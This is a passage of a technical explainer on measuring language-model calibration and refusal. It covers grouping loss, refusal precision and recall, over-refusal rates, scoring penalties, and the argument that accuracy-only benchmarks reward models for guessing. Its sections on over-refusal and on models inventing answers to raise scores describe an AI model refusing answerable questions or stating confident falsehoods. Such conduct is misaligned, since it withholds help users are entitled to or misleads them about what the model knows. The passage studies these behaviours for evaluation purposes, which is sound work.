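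With only 200 questions, small differences in this table mean little. The three runs used the same questions, so the variation between runs doesn't show how much the scores would change with different questions.

### Different questions with the same confidence

A low ECE can also hide errors that cancel out among answers given with the same confidence. Suppose a model gives the birth dates of famous people and states 70% confidence every time. The test has equal numbers of people from two countries, and the model is right 95% of the time about people from the first and 45% of the time about people from the second. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is 0, even though its confidence is 25 percentage points too low for the first country and 25 points too high for the second.

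*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the resulting loss the grouping loss. With the Brier score, it is the variance of the real chance of being correct among answers with the same confidence, averaged over all answers. In the example it is 0.25², or 0.0625. The model's expected Brier score of 0.21 is the sum of this grouping loss, a calibration loss of 0, and 0.1475 that would remain even if the model stated 95% for the answers with a 95% chance of being correct and 45% for those with a 45% chance.

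Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, while grouping loss measures how much the real chance of being correct varies among answers at the same level. A model that always states its average accuracy has no resolution, so all the variation in its real chance of being correct is grouping loss.

*Uncertainty in the LLM era* (Varoquaux, 2025) gives a real counterpart to the birth-date example. It shows calibration curves for the language model Mistral 7B on birth dates, with separate curves for people from Germany, the United States, India, France and China. The curves differ, so the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy depending on the person's nationality. In a simpler case, Khan and Misri's model was overconfident on questions with many options and underconfident on those with few.

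Nobody can observe a model's real chance of being correct on a single question. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore divide the questions into groups using features of the input, for example with a decision tree. They then compare accuracy between groups at the same confidence, using data that was not used to choose the groups. Some of the loss goes undetected if the groups miss relevant features. The choice of features also affects what the loss means. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its chance of being correct on that question is either 0 or 1, so any confidence between 0 and 1 counts as an error. For the estimate to be useful, researchers have to specify which differences between questions a good confidence score should reflect.

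Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, developed more efficient estimators and found substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions. The loss was lower for larger models and for instruction-tuned models. In an earlier abstract, they reported that instruction tuning amplified the loss, so the finding about tuning is less secure than the one about size. They also used their estimates to decide which questions to pass from a small model to a larger one, and got higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods.

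*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2025) argues that average calibration is hard to interpret when someone has to make a decision about a particular answer, and proposes requiring calibration within groups of questions and answers instead. This makes a stated confidence more meaningful, but each group has fewer answers, so chance affects its score more.

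### Answers in free text

Most of these experiments used questions with short answers or a list of options. When a model writes its answer freely, two differently worded responses may mean the same thing, so agreement has to be measured another way. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sample many responses to each question and have a language model group them by meaning. They take the most common meaning as the answer and its share of the responses as the confidence, then compute ECE with ten equal-width bins.

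Using the same responses to choose the answer and to measure its share makes the confidence too high on average. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common answer in ten samples will have an average share of 0.62, although its real probability is 0.50. Wang, Xiao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its share in another, which gives an average of 0.50 here.

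They prove that, on questions where the top two answers are close, the version with separate samples has a lower ECE. For some of these questions, however, the lower ECE is the less accurate measurement, because it is farther from the value that unlimited samples would give.

Their experiments covered five commercial models and three question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The version with separate samples had a lower ECE than verbalized confidence for most combinations of model and question set. Wang, Xiao and colleagues stress that agreement is not the same as correctness, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Grouping by meaning can also introduce errors, since the model that does it may merge answers with different meanings or separate answers with the same meaning.

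The evidence is broader for long answers with several reasoning steps. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses to scientific and mathematical questions from up to 20 models. They found that agreement on the final answer was well calibrated, while verbalized confidence was unrelated to accuracy in models tuned to follow instructions. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated verbalized confidence before measuring its ECE, so the lower ECE in their table need not conflict with this finding.

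The study by Müller and colleagues reports the correlation between the midpoint of each confidence bin and the accuracy in that bin, but this correlation can miss overconfidence. If a model's accuracy were exactly half its stated confidence at every level, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although the model would be badly overconfident. Müller and colleagues also report ECE and calibration plots, which would reveal such an error.

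### Taking a number at face value

Despite these faults, ECE helps show whether a reader can take the stated confidence at face value, which the Brier score alone does not. Suppose a model gives the 13 correct answers in the invented data a confidence of 0.60 and the seven wrong ones 0.50, like the forecaster who announces 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry one. Its Brier score is 0.19, better than that of both the original confidences and the constant, but its ECE of 0.435 shows how misleading the percentages are.

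In a milder example from ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.110). Sonnet's stated percentages were closer to its actual accuracy on these questions, but Opus did better on calibration and discrimination combined.

Resolution or AUROC matters more than ECE to a developer who has enough graded answers to build a conversion table. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question has no such table and has to take the stated percentage at face value, so a low ECE on similar questions is useful.

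## What refusal precision and recall count, and why they trade off

To compute refusal precision and recall, an evaluator sorts the questions into four groups by whether the model refused each one and whether it should have.

Suppose the imaginary model refuses whenever its confidence is below 0.7, and a refusal counts as warranted if the forced answer is wrong. The 20 invented answers then divide like this:

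| | Forced answer wrong | Forced answer right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Answered | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 |

$$\text{refusal precision} = \frac{\text{warranted refusals}}{\text{all refusals}} = \frac{5}{8} = 0.625$$

$$\text{refusal recall} = \frac{\text{warranted refusals}}{\text{all questions warranting refusal}} = \frac{5}{7} = 0.71$$

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{unwarranted refusals}}{\text{all questions the model should answer}} = \frac{3}{13} = 0.23$$

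The three unwarranted refusals lower precision, which is the share of all refusals that were warranted. They also raise the over-refusal rate, which is the number of unwarranted refusals divided by the number of questions the model could have answered correctly.

If a model never refuses, its refusal precision is 0 divided by 0. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, records this as 0, so a precision of 0 in that study can mean either that every refusal was unwarranted or that the model never refused.

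### Other names for the same quantities

| Quantity | Other names |
|---|---|
| Refusal precision | Abstention precision |
| Refusal recall | Abstention recall, prudence score, correct refusal rate, sometimes "abstention rate" |
| 1 − refusal recall | Missed refusal rate |
| Over-refusal rate | Over-conservativeness score, false refusal rate, over-abstention rate |
| Share of all questions refused | Refusal rate, abstention rate |
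| Share of all questions answered | Coverage, acceptance rate |

"Abstention rate" is the most confusing of these terms. Wen and colleagues use it for the share of all questions that the model refuses. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses it for refusal recall, the share of questions the model should refuse that it does refuse. If a model refuses 90 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 100 answerable ones, its abstention rate is 0.50 by the first definition and 0.90 by the second.

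*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) introduced the prudence score to compare a model before and after training it to admit ignorance. A question warrants refusal if the model got it wrong or said it didn't know before the training. The score leaves out any such question that the trained model answers correctly, so it can differ slightly from ordinary recall. Developers still report the score. HTX and Mistral AI's *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) gives 0.736 for a model built for Singapore's public sector.

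*RefusalBench* (2025) uses a "correct refusal rate", which is refusal recall on unanswerable questions, and a stricter "refusal accuracy", which also requires the model to give the right category of reason for refusing.

### Precision and recall of answers

Some papers report precision and recall for answers instead of refusals. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) defines precision as the share of a model's answers that are correct, and recall as the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. With the threshold at 0.7, the 20 invented answers have an answer precision of 10/12 (0.83) and an answer recall of 10/20 (0.50). Extra refusals can never raise answer recall or lower refusal recall, so a reader who confuses the two will misread the result.

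El Hamdani and colleagues asked small open models 8,920 questions about laws and court cases, with and without an instruction to say "I don't know" when they couldn't answer. One of the models was SaulLM, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on legal text. When the prompt contained worked examples, SaulLM got 62.9% of all questions right without the instruction. With it, SaulLM refused 39.8% of all questions and got 48.9% right.

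We can estimate SaulLM's refusal precision and recall from these figures if we assume that the instruction didn't change the answers it still gave. SaulLM refused 39.8% of the questions. It lost correct answers to 14.0% of all questions by refusing, so the other 25.8% would have been errors. Its refusal precision is therefore 25.8/39.8, or 0.65. Without the instruction it was wrong on 37.1% of the questions, so its refusal recall is 25.8/37.1, or 0.70.

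| SaulLM's prompt | Share refused | Answer precision | Answer recall | Refusal precision | Refusal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With worked examples | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Without examples | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Without examples, SaulLM's refusal recall was very high, mainly because it refused 86% of the questions. Refusing the same share at random would have achieved almost the same recall, with a precision of about 0.39 (the error rate), compared with SaulLM's 0.40.

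*From Evidence to Judgment* calculates precision and recall separately for refusals and for the decision to answer. Its answer recall is the share of answerable questions that the model attempted, whether or not it got them right. Of the paper's 736 questions, 608 are answerable, so a model that attempts them all has an answer recall of 1 and a refusal recall of 0, and makes the right decision about whether to answer on 82.6% of the questions.

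### Labels fixed in advance

These figures mean little until the evaluator has decided which refusals were warranted. One answer key gives each question the same label, answerable or unanswerable, for every model.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with labels of this kind. The questions that models should refuse have unknown, outdated or subjective answers, false premises, missing details or an unclear meaning. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Some of the unanswerable questions are mathematics and science problems with the background deleted, and the originals serve as answerable controls.

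Fixed labels make models easy to compare, because every model is scored on the same questions with the same key. They also work when no correct answer exists, and they don't require a second query. The evaluator still has to recognize a refusal, which may be worded in many ways. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model for this, and it was 88% accurate on a sample of responses that people had labelled.

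The main weakness of a fixed label is that it doesn't depend on what the model knows. Itai and colleagues built pairs of questions such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. A refusal counts as warranted for the invented book and as over-refusal for the real one. But if the real book were obscure and the model had never learned its author, refusing would be the honest response and would still count as over-refusal. Ravikumar points out that questions beyond a model's knowledge are harder to label than questions nobody can answer, because they differ from model to model.

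A model can also do well on fixed labels by noticing that a question lacks a detail needed to answer it, which doesn't require the model to judge its own memory. Some labels also become outdated. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question about current events as unanswerable if its answer changed after the latest knowledge cut-off among their models, but a newer model may know the new answer.

If every question in a test is unanswerable, any model that refuses at least one question has a precision of 1, and its recall equals its refusal rate. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on both, so the test needs answerable questions too.

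### Forced answers as the key

The other answer key counts a refusal as warranted if the model being tested gives a wrong answer when forced to answer. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) defined a knowledge gap by a model's wrong answers. They considered defining it by what was missing from the training data or the model's parameters, but decided against this because users see a model's output and not its parameters. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) applies the same rule to nine datasets, three of which include questions with no definite answer.

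This key is closer to the idea of a model knowing what it knows, because it depends on the model's own mistakes. Pan and colleagues ask again only the questions that the model refused, so their key combines grades from two prompts. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first requiring an answer to all 1,000 of its multiple-choice questions, then asking them again with an added option to decline.

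With either procedure, a lucky guess can make a sensible refusal look wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 40. It answers the 60 and refuses the 40, which is perfect self-knowledge. When the evaluator forces it to answer the 40, it guesses 10 correctly. Its refusal precision is then 30/40, or 0.75, and its over-refusal rate is 10/70, or about 0.14. Lucky guesses are rarer with questions that offer no options, such as SimpleQA's.

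Conversely, bad luck can make an overcautious refusal look warranted, because a model that would answer a question correctly nine times out of ten may still get it wrong when forced to answer.

Sampling several forced answers reduces both problems, but the evaluator then has to decide how many must be correct for a question to count as known. In one of their training methods, Yang, Chern and colleagues sampled ten answers and treated a question as known if at least one was right. Under that rule, a model guessing blindly on four-option questions would appear to know 94% of them. Yang, Chern and colleagues call using correctness to approximate knowledge "far from perfect".

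### Formulas that mix the two keys

The survey by Wen and colleagues uses fixed labels in its formula for precision. Its formula for recall also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed refusals, as the forced-answer key would. If a question is answerable but the model doesn't know the answer, refusing lowers precision and answering wrongly lowers recall.

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 unanswerable questions. On 100 answerable questions, it gets 70 right and 25 wrong and refuses five. Its precision is 80/85, or 0.94. Its recall is 0.80 if only the unanswerable questions count, but 80/125, or 0.64, by the survey's formula. If the model then learns to refuse the 25 answerable questions it got wrong, recall by the survey's formula rises to 0.80, but precision falls to 80/110, or 0.73, even though each new refusal prevents an error.

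*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Arctic science, uses this recall formula and states that the result differs from recall computed only on questions with no correct option. Readers of other papers may have to work out which key each formula uses.

### Moving the threshold

With the forced-answer key, the 20 invented answers give these results at different thresholds:

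| Refuse if confidence is | Refusals | Warranted | Precision | Recall | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Below 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Below 0.7 | 8 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Below 0.9 | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Any value | 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold never lowers recall, because the model still refuses everything it refused before and may correctly refuse more. Precision falls only if the newly refused answers are wrong less often than those already refused. When the model refuses everything, precision equals its error rate, which is 7/20 here. Refusing questions at random gives the same precision on average.

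A confidence threshold seems to be a reasonable approximation of how a language model decides to refuse, though the model doesn't necessarily compare a number with a cut-off. Kumaran and colleagues predicted four models' refusals from the confidence the models had in answers they had earlier been forced to give. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as the alternative explanations they tested, such as how easily the relevant facts could be found in outside sources. The threshold is blurred, because the probability of refusing rises gradually as confidence falls.

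### The trade-off with calibrated confidence

For a calibrated model, precision falls steadily as recall rises. Suppose its confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it refuses whenever its confidence is below $t$. It then refuses a share $t$ of the questions. Among answers with confidence $c$, a share $1-c$ are wrong, so as a share of all questions, the warranted refusals are

$$\int_0^t (1-c)\,dc = t - \frac{t^2}{2}$$

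Dividing by the share refused gives precision. Half of all the forced answers are wrong, so dividing by ½ gives recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t - t^2/2}{t} = 1 - \frac{t}{2} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{t - t^2/2}{1/2} = 2t - t^2$$

The over-refusal rate is $t^2$, by a similar calculation.

| Threshold $t$ | Precision | Recall | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
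| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 catches most of the remaining errors, but on average 65% of the answers the model newly withholds are right. As the threshold rises, each further refusal is less likely to be warranted than those before it.

The trade-off comes from uncertainty about individual answers. Of the answers with confidence 0.3, 30% are right, and no confidence threshold can separate them from the wrong ones. If the model could give every right answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer a confidence of 0, refusing the answers with confidence 0 would achieve perfect precision and recall.

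Feng and colleagues compared many ways of deciding when Mistral-7B, a small open model, should refuse multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The precision and recall of three of them, worked out here from the accuracy figures they published, show a similar pattern:

| How the model decides to refuse | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability below a threshold | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Verbalized confidence below a threshold | 0.63 | 0.66 |
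| Other models' arguments usually change its answer | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Mistral-7B got about half the questions wrong, so random refusals would have a precision of 0.50. The three results come from different methods, not from three thresholds on one scale, so a better method could improve both precision and recall. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing a method according to whether an application needs more questions answered or fewer mistakes.

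### When precision rises or jumps

The invented answers depart from the smooth pattern because the model's confidence ranks them poorly. Half the answers at 0.30 are wrong, compared with three-quarters of those at 0.65. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 adds six refusals, four of them warranted, so precision and recall both rise. Raising it again to 0.9 makes the model also refuse the four answers at 0.85, all of which are correct, so precision falls and recall stays the same. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore worse than 0.7 for this model, however much one values caution.

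Precision can be low even when a model refuses only its least confident answers. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that, in general, a precision-recall curve can start at any precision between 0 and 1. For refusals, that starting precision depends on how often the least confident answers are wrong. If a model gives some easy questions a confidence of 0 because it misunderstood the instructions, its curve starts low.

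Chance also makes the curve jagged. A threshold that produces two refusals can only have a precision of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the left-hand end of a measured curve is usually unreliable.

### Precision depends on the error rate

Suppose a model refuses 70% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right. If it would get half of 1,000 questions wrong, it makes 350 warranted refusals and 50 unwarranted ones, for a precision of 0.875. If it would get only a tenth wrong, it makes 70 warranted refusals and 90 unwarranted ones, and precision falls to 0.44. In both cases, recall is 70% and the over-refusal rate is 10%.

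With $e$ for the share of forced answers that are wrong, $R$ for refusal recall and $F$ for the over-refusal rate, the formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,e}{R\,e + F\,(1-e)}$$

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) studies this relationship for classifiers in general and shows how to predict the curve for a different mix of cases. For language models, the relationship means a more accurate model can have lower refusal precision even if it is just as good at separating the questions it would get wrong from the rest. The precision of random refusals equals, on average, the share of forced answers that are wrong, so a precision of 0.44 is more than four times the random level when a tenth are wrong, while 0.875 is less than twice the random level when half are wrong.

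With fixed labels, whoever builds the test chooses the proportion of questions that a model should refuse. Itai and colleagues make it half, while only 17.4% of the questions in *From Evidence to Judgment* are unanswerable. A model with a recall of 0.7 and an over-refusal rate of 0.1 on both tests would have a precision of 0.875 on the first and 0.60 on the second. Comparing recall and the over-refusal rate avoids this distortion, though both can still change if one set of questions is harder to judge.

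### How calibration error relates to refusal

A constant confidence of 0.65 gave the 20 invented answers an ECE of 0, but it is no use for deciding when to refuse, because any threshold makes the model refuse either every question or none.

Confidence can also be badly calibrated and still guide refusals well. Halving every confidence in the invented data raises the ten-bin ECE from 0.215 to about 0.30, but it doesn't change the order of the answers. Refusing below 0.35 now selects the same eight questions that refusing below 0.7 did before. Any change to the confidences that keeps their order leaves the whole precision-recall curve unchanged.

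The threshold has to change with the confidences, however. A user who kept it at 0.7 after the halving would get no answers. Calibration therefore matters for refusal when someone takes a threshold such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" at face value, without testing its effect.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied classifiers that answer only when a score is high enough. They conclude that merely rescaling confidence does little to make such classifiers more accurate at a given coverage, because it rarely changes which answers rank highest. Improving refusals requires information that changes this ranking.

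Two common corrections can still change the curve. One is isotonic regression, which can give the same confidence to answers that had different ones. Fitted to the 20 answers in the invented example, it gives the eight least confident answers a confidence of 0.375 and the other 12 a confidence of 0.833. The ECE on those same answers falls to 0, and refusing the lower group still gives a precision of 0.625 and a recall of 0.71. But because the eight answers now tie, the model can no longer use a confidence threshold to refuse only two or four questions.

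Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the order of a model's confidence across questions only when each question has two options, though it is often described as preserving order, including by Kumaran and colleagues. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and those of another 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. It is more confident in its answer to the first question. A temperature of 0.5 changes the two top probabilities to 0.52 and 0.69, which reverses the order.

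### What refusals do to calibration error

Refusing some questions changes the ECE of the remaining answers even if no confidence changes. With ten equal-width bins, the invented answers give:

| Refuse if confidence is | Answers left | Their ECE |
|---|---|---|
| (No refusals) | 20 | 0.215 |
| Below 0.5 | 18 | 0.217 |
| Below 0.6 | 16 | 0.238 |
| Below 0.7 | 12 | 0.183 |
| Below 0.9 | 8 | 0.200 |

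Refusing below 0.7 removes the four answers at 0.65, which had the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. Refusing below 0.6 removes only answers with smaller gaps on average, so the score gets worse. The model's ability to judge its own answers is the same in every row.

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) uses refusal to lower a model's calibration error on the inputs it answers. It considers a model that is calibrated on one recognizable kind of input and miscalibrated on the rest. If the model answers only the first kind, its calibration error on those answers is 0. This helps the people who receive the answers, but it makes ECE a poor basis for comparing models that refuse different questions.

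Including refusals in the ECE calculation doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal contains no answer to be confident in. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested fourteen models with instructions to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no answer. The share of refusals with a reported confidence of 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across models. When they didn't report 0, eleven models mostly reported 1, and two mostly reported values such as 0.95 to 0.98. Those two may have been stating their confidence that refusing was right. If an evaluator graded these refusals as wrong answers, a sensible refusal with a confidence of 1 would count as the worst possible overconfidence. The study therefore computes ECE only on answers.

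Feng and colleagues instead apply the ECE formula to refusal decisions, comparing the estimated probability that the model should refuse with how often refusing was correct. This "abstain ECE" works if the probability is meant as an estimate of being wrong. Using how often a model refuses a question would be misleading, because a good rule may be to refuse every time the chance of error exceeds one half. A model that follows this rule refuses a question with a 60% chance of error 100% of the time, and the difference of 40 percentage points reflects its rule rather than a misjudgement. For a related reason, Pan and colleagues prefer to compare only the order of the two probabilities, since the absolute gaps change whenever a model becomes more or less willing to refuse overall.

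## Single scores that weigh refusals against errors

If one model has higher refusal precision and another has higher refusal recall, the better choice depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal. Evaluators often want a single number anyway because practitioners rank models, as Ravikumar observes, and several separate rates don't produce a ranking.

A single score has to give errors a weight. This weight is explicit in some scores, while in others it is implicit in the formula and varies from model to model. We can find it from the score's break-even chance, which is how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it raises the score more than refusing would.

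The table shows six scores for the 20 invented answers. A refusal is warranted if the forced answer is wrong. $k$ is the number of points deducted for a wrong answer.

| Refuse if confidence is | Accuracy | SimpleQA F-score | Refusal F1 | Recall − over-refusal | Mean score, $k=1$ | Mean score, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No refusals) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Below 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
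| Below 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Below 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Below 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Any value | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the scores are highest when the model refuses below 0.7. Accuracy and the SimpleQA F-score are highest when it never refuses.

### Two F-scores

An F-score, or F1, is the harmonic mean of two rates, which is low if either rate is low. For refusal precision and recall, it simplifies to

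$$\text{refusal F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{warranted refusals}}{\text{all refusals} + \text{all questions warranting refusal}}$$

Refusing when confidence is below 0.7 gives an F1 of 10/15, or 0.67. The main weakness of F1 is that a model with a high error rate can score well by refusing everything. Its recall is then 1 and its precision equals its error rate $e$, so its F1 is $2e/(1+e)$. Refusing everything gives 0.52 for the invented answers, but 0.95 for a model that would get 90% of the questions wrong.

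The F-score that SimpleQA uses combines two different rates, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With $c$ for the share of all questions that are correct and $r$ for the share refused, these are $c$ and $c/(1-r)$, and their harmonic mean is

$$\text{F-score} = \frac{2c}{2-r}$$

This F-score takes little compute because it doesn't require forcing the model to answer questions it refused. But when the imaginary model starts refusing questions on which its confidence is below 0.7, its F-score falls from 0.65 to 0.625, even though it avoids five wrong answers and loses only three right ones.

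If a model attempts $A$ of $n$ questions and gets $C$ right, its F-score is $2C/(n+A)$. Another attempt with a chance $p$ of being right adds 1 to the denominator and an average of $2p$ to the numerator, so it raises the score on average if $p$ is more than half the current F-score. This break-even chance is never above 0.5, because an F-score can't exceed 1, and it is much lower for weak models. In the SimpleQA results from Pan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 has an F-score of 0.35 and Gemma-3-12B has one of 0.06. Guessing would raise GPT-4.1's score whenever it had more than about an 18% chance of being right, and Gemma's whenever it had more than about a 3% chance.

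For refusal F1, a similar calculation shows that refusing raises the score when the chance of error is more than half the current score. Answering is therefore the better choice only if the answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, and a higher chance is needed if the model's F1 is below 1. If a paper reports "F1" without saying which kind, the score could encourage or discourage guessing.

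### Refusal recall minus over-refusal

Subtracting the over-refusal rate from refusal recall gives 5/7 − 3/13 = 0.48 for the invented answers with the threshold at 0.7. A model that never refuses or always refuses scores 0, and one that refuses at random scores 0 on average.

HTX and Mistral AI report a rescaled version called the honesty score:

$$\text{honesty} = \frac{\text{refusal recall} + (1 - \text{over-refusal rate})}{2}$$

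Rescaling the score gives the useless strategies 0.5 instead of 0. Phoenix-VL 1.5 has an honesty score of 0.869 and a refusal recall of 0.736, which implies that it refused almost none of the questions it should have answered. Without the rescaling, its honesty score would be about 0.74.

If recall and the over-refusal rate stay the same, this score does not depend on how many questions warrant refusal. However, the weight it gives an error depends on the model. In the invented data, seven questions warrant refusal and 13 do not, so a missed refusal lowers the score by 1/7 and an unnecessary one lowers it by 1/13. Refusing therefore improves the score if the chance of error is above 7/20, which means the chance of being right is below 13/20, the model's accuracy. By the same rule, a model with 95% accuracy would improve its score by refusing a question it had a 94% chance of getting right,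 which few users would want.

### A stated penalty for wrong answers

An evaluator can instead choose the price directly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and a refusal earns 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns an average of

$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is more than 0, the value of refusing, when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The break-even chance is therefore 0 with no penalty, 0.5 when $k$ is 1, 0.75 when it is 3 and 0.9 when it is 9, and it is the same for every model. Ravikumar points out that this is the rule from Chow's 1970 paper, and that the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal affect a ranking only through the break-even chance. So any choice of points ranks models in the same order as some value of $k$, as long as a refusal is worth less than a right answer and no less than a wrong one.

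On the 20 answers, refusing below 0.7 raises the mean score from 0.30 to 0.40 when $k$ is 1, and from −0.40 to 0.20 when $k$ is 3. But when $k$ is 1, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. A model that treated its confidence as that chance would therefore refuse only below 0.5 and score 0.30, the same as if it answered everything. It would miss the higher score because it would give the four answers at 0.65, of which only one is right.

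When $k$ is 9, the model scores best by refusing everything. Even its answers at 0.95 confidence are right only 75% of the time, below the 90% needed to justify answering.

### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy is the case where $k$ is 0, so a guess can never lower the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in exams because a blank earns nothing. Suppose Model A says when it is unsure and never makes anything up, while Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets higher accuracy, so a developer who optimizes for accuracy will tend to end up with it. Kalai and colleagues argue that more hallucination tests won't solve this while most influential tests still use accuracy, and that the scoring of those tests should change.

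Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that refusing is never the best choice when a correct answer earns a point and errors and refusals both score 0. Since some answer must be correct, at least one possible answer has a positive chance of earning the point, whatever the model believes. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which refused often and made far fewer errors. Of ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

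Their remedy is an "open rubric", which tells the model how the test treats wrong answers and refusals. The instructions can state the penalty for a wrong answer or, equivalently, offer partial credit for refusing. A penalty of 3 creates the same incentive as 75% credit for a refusal and none for a wrong answer. They argue that a test should state the penalty because the appropriate size depends on the situation. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator.

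To see which scores would favour a method that reduces errors, they had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and refused if they weren't. Each cell shows the mean score without this check and then with it:

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | $k=1$, penalty not stated | $k=1$, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
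| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises every score that includes a penalty for errors, even when the evaluator doesn't tell the model about the penalty. The penalty alone is therefore enough to reverse the incentive. Telling the model about the penalty lets it adjust how often it refuses, if it is able to.

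When the rubric was stated and there was no penalty, the check also appeared to raise accuracy by 0.01 or 0.02. But in this case the check was effectively a different method, because the model chose the better of its two answers instead of refusing.

### Replies to the argument

The proof shows what accuracy rewards, and the experiment shows that a useful check would score badly on it, but neither shows how much of the hallucination in released models results from developers chasing benchmark scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another source of the same incentive. Developers often train models on human preferences, and people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The paper adds that using language models as judges makes the problem worse. Changing how benchmarks treat refusals would not remove these incentives.

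Ravikumar considers a stronger objection, that several companies have trained their models to refuse better without any reform of the main benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the 2025 paper, says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less. Ravikumar replies that such training helps mainly where a model can detect its own uncertainty, and conjectures that it does not help where the model is confident in a wrong answer. He would stop calling reform a requirement if training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable test of calibrated refusal. For now, developers can make progress without new scoring, but they get no credit for it under accuracy, as the proof shows.

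Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their proposal. People rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. The categories right, wrong and refused also don't cover useful hedges such as "I would guess".

### Reporting a range of penalties

No single penalty for wrong answers suits both a trivia game and a medical question, so Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks publish scores across a range of penalties. Readers can then use the ranking for the penalty that fits their purpose. Calculating these scores requires only the shares of right and wrong answers, because a model's score is the first share minus $k$ times the second, where $k$ is the penalty.

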